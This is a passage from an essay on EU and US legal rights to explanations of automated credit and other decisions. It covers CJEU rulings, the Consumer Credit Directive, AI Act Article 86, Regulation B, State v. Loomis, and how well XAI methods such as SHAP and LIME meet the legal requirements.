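As a general rule, Austrian law used to deny access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

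The ruling gives no formula for the balancing, and earlier national cases are only a rough guide. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that courts generally let companies withhold source code and exact parameters. Customers could learn the kinds of data used, the main factors and the role of automation, but not enough to recalculate their own scores.

Courts also disagreed about whether the explanation had to cover the individual case. The court of appeal in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required only the weights that factors carry across all cases. An advocate general, who advises the CJEU, wanted customers to get both those weights and the reasons for their own result. The 2025 ruling seems closer to the advocate general's view, because it requires the company to explain how it used the individual customer's data. Metikos and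 Ausloos (2024), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, examined cases from courts and authorities across the EU. They expect the AI Act to raise similar questions about what an explanation must cover, what it must contain and how to balance it against competing interests.

Telling people what would have changed a simple score makes it hard to stop them from recalculating it. The three letters that revealed the lender's formula all gave counterfactuals of the kind the Court recommends. An authority could deal with this by considering how useful each detail would be to each side. It might order the lender to tell Ana that applicants in area B face a higher threshold, but not how much higher. Ana would then have grounds for a complaint without the lender disclosing the number a competitor would need to copy the rule.

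The process can be slow, but some courts have acted quickly since the ruling. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a May 2025 order in which an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met the new standard.

### When a score counts as a decision

CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions as Article 22 defines them. Rijo lists three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company can't avoid these rules by having an employee approve every score without thinking, because official guidelines require human involvement to be more than "a token review".

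These conditions left a gap when two firms shared the work. A credit agency could argue that it only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. The lender might not know how the agency had calculated the number, so the applicant could not get an explanation from either.

The CJEU closed most of this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The agency then owes the applicant an explanation. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the judgment did not determine what the explanation must contain, which is why CK's case was still necessary.

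"Draws strongly" has no numerical definition. If a lender refused 98% of the applicants below an agency's cut-off, it would be hard to deny that the lender drew strongly on the score. If the lender's staff studied every file and approved half of those applicants, the agency would have a good argument that the lender made the decision.

The second lender's applicants get a more careful decision but may lose the GDPR right to an explanation of it. The same could happen under the arrangement Buijsman favours, in which a person decides every doubtful case without help from the model. That person could still explain the decision, but Article 15(1)(h) might not require an explanation.

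The firm legally required to explain a decision may also be unable to do so. Jankov and Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that such organisations often lack the evidence they need. *SAFE White Paper 116* adds that a bank using an opaque score may struggle to tell whether the score is wrong, let alone correct it. A lender that buys a model should therefore insist on a contract that gives it the records to explain its decisions.

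### Three European rights compared

EU law now contains three rights to an explanation, which overlap but have different conditions.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The person whose data the company processed | A consumer whose creditworthiness the lender assessed | A person who considers that a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights |
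| Whom they ask | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | The lender | The deployer |
| What the right covers | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions with such effects that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk AI system |
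| What they should get | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | A clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Starting date | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | See below |

The new Consumer Credit Directive is the most useful of the three for Ana. Górski points out that automated processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment, so the lender can't avoid the duty by showing that an employee made the final decision. The directive also lets her ask for human intervention, give her side, and request a review of both the assessment and the refusal. The GDPR offers similar safeguards for many fully automated decisions, including the right to contest them. Because the credit rules are a directive,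 Ana would rely on the national law that implements them, which member states were supposed to adopt by November 2025.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive covers that. It matters more to a job applicant whom an employer rejects based on a screening system's output. Article 86 also covers only systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes those that assess creditworthiness but leaves out those that detect financial fraud. If a fraud filter blocked Ana's application before it reached the loan model, she might have to rely on the GDPR.

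Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the AI Act's main deadline for these high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, but it depends on the same category of system, so a rejected job applicant would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

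None of these rights seems to help a biologist when an AI company's safety filter blocks their question. One blocked question is unlikely to affect a person as seriously as a refused loan, and the filter is not a credit assessment. A company might find it harder to justify withholding an explanation if it shut someone out of a service they needed for work.

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. According to Rijo, British law has permitted significant automated decisions since February 2026 as long as the company provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

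### What regulators, journalists and researchers can see

All three rights belong to the affected person, but regulators can see much more. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation on the system's design, logic, parameters and performance. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can also demand the source code under Article 74(13). They must give reasons for the request, and can make it only when testing and the other documents have proved insufficient.

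For Ana's lender, the documentation should be enough to reveal the area rule. For a neural network, the source code would show how the developers built and ran the model, but not what it learned, which is stored in the weights. An authority that read the code without testing the trained model might learn very little about how it treats area B.

A data protection authority can also see the secret material when it balances a trade secret against a customer's right. But it uses the material to decide what that one customer should get, and most of it may never reach anyone else.

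Journalists and researchers can't use any of the three rights to ask about other people's decisions, but they can ask applicants to use their own rights and share the answers. If the lender complied fully with the CJEU's ruling, one answer would be enough to show that the lender considers addresses. The journalist would still need data on many decisions to measure how much worse applicants from area B do, and none of the three rights requires the lender to provide it.

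In some places, journalists can use a public records request to get scores from a public body, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. They couldn't do this with Ana's lender because it is a private company.

### Reasons for refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given applicants who are refused credit a right to the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

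The official commentary on Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the actual reasons for its decision, even if an applicant would not see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. The lender can't omit a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A list this short reveals little of the formula, so there is less need to weigh disclosure against trade secret protection.

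Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons in more than one way. It can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. SHAP values also depend on the choice of reference group.

Suppose Ana's lender uses the single-threshold version of its rule, which takes 10 points off anyone in area B. If people who only just pass have an average income of 27 and the same debt as Ana, and a tenth of them live in area B, she is 5 points above them on income, level on debt and 9 points below on address. Her address is then the main reason. If she is instead compared with all applicants, and their average income is 45 but the other figures are the same, she is 13 points below on income and 9 below on address. Her income then comes first, but her address should still be listed second. Ana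 could therefore learn more from an American notice than she did from the lender's letter, although the notice would not give her a figure to aim for.

The version with two thresholds is less certain. The lender might claim that it scored only income and debt, not the address. Ana could reply that the Act requires the lender to give its reasons for the refusal, and that the address was one of them.

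People have had less success challenging secret formulas outside credit decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016), Eric Loomis objected that a judge had consulted his COMPAS risk score before sentencing him. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because its owner treated the formula as a trade secret, and that this denied him due process.

The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the facts about himself on which the score relied and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from treating the score as the deciding factor, and it required reports that contain one to include a warning to judges that the formula is secret and that studies have questioned how it classifies minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

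The CJEU requires the company to show its secret to someone independent, while the Wisconsin court left the formula secret and tried to limit its influence. The Wisconsin approach works only if judges give the score little weight, which is hard to verify. Checking the facts behind the score also doesn't show whether a mistake changed it, which was Glenn Rodríguez's problem.

Some American states are going further. Rijo reports that California's new duties for businesses that use automated decision technology apply from January 2027.

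### Whether explanation methods satisfy the rules

Researchers doubt that the standard explanation methods are enough to comply with these laws. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined what the GDPR, the duties of company managers, and the rules on product safety and liability each require of an explanation. It found that each area of law requires different properties and that existing methods did not fully meet the requirements, especially on whether an explanation is correct and how confident anyone can be in it.

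In a 2026 systematic review, three of the same researchers, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, examined studies that try to connect law and explanation methods. According to SmarterArticles, they found that this literature mostly fails to do so. They also read the CJEU's ruling as granting a genuine right to an explanation of the specific decision, however complex the processing. If they are right, a lender can't refuse to explain a decision on the ground that its network is too complicated.

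*The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed legal scholars explanations from current methods and asked for their views. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The scholars' views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and some lacked the technical knowledge needed to judge the explanations.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and the researchers changed all of them after checking the literature. The team's legal expert then determined which properties each part of the AI Act requires.

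For Article 86, they decided that an explanation must name only features that mattered, leave out none that did, stay stable when the case changes slightly, and be short. Resistance to deliberate manipulation counts half. They sort these properties into three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and calculate

group score = Σ λ × (rating ÷ 5) ÷ Σ λ

where λ is 1 for a full requirement and ½ for a partial one. The overall score is the average of the three groups. The table applies this formula to the ratings of four methods. DiCE is a program that searches for counterfactuals.

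| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity (shorter is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP scores clearly highest, but its lead depends on top ratings for faithfulness. Those ratings seem generous, because a lender can choose a reference group that keeps a decisive feature, such as Ana's address, out of the explanation. If SHAP were rated 3 instead of 5 on both faithfulness properties, its overall score would fall to 0.67 and anchors would rank first. Sovrano and colleagues found that their rankings held when they changed λ by up to 0.2, but this does not test the ratings.

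They also stress that a high score does not prove compliance. The exercise is more useful for ruling out methods. LIME does badly on every requirement except brevity, and a lender that relied on it alone would have trouble defending the choice.

Górski objects to using technical methods to satisfy the law. His paper combines an analysis of EU law with his experience of building such systems. In earlier studies, lawyers who saw the output of explanation tools were often unsure how to interpret it. Górski calls technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction" and argues that even the source code, the weights and the training data would give an ordinary customer nothing to act on.

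Górski wants companies to justify their decisions instead of describing the inner workings of their models. Judges don't have to describe which neurons fired while they considered a case, but they do have to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from these to the verdict. A judge who consults an expert witness can't just write that the expert has decided, and in his view a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score. The official guidelines on the GDPR offer some support for this view, since they call for companies to explain why the data they use are pertinent.

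A justification would require the lender to defend using Ana's address, which no feature attribution can do. But Górski's analogy also reveals a risk, because judges sometimes reach a verdict for one reason and defend it with another. Ana's lender could write a persuasive justification based entirely on her income and debt, and a language model could write thousands of these. Górski suggests using language models to write justifications, with logical rules to keep them accurate. Those rules would have to tie each justification to what the lender's model did. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" supports this requirement, so a company should probably supply both the real basis of the decision and its reasons for thinking that basis acceptable.

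The best reply to the sceptics is that they expect too much from a single explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that common explanation methods rarely prove a decision wrong, but neither the GDPR nor the Consumer Credit Directive requires proof before someone can ask for a review. Ana needs only enough information to make a specific complaint, and then a person has to look at her case. Because the owner has the model, it can also go beyond the standard methods and send her one letter that lists the features that counted, reports the result of testing a different address and gives its reasons for using addresses.

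This reply is convincing for Ana's lender but weaker for a large network, where there may be no short, accurate account of how the model used someone's data. The CJEU has not yet had to decide whether an approximate account is enough in such a case, or whether the company should have used a model it could explain.

The right to a review is also limited, because the employee who handles Ana's complaint works for the lender and will normally apply its rules. If the lender's policy is to demand more from people in area B, the employee may confirm that the decision followed that policy. To change the policy, she would need a regulator or a court to find it unlawful, or enough publicity to embarrass the lender.
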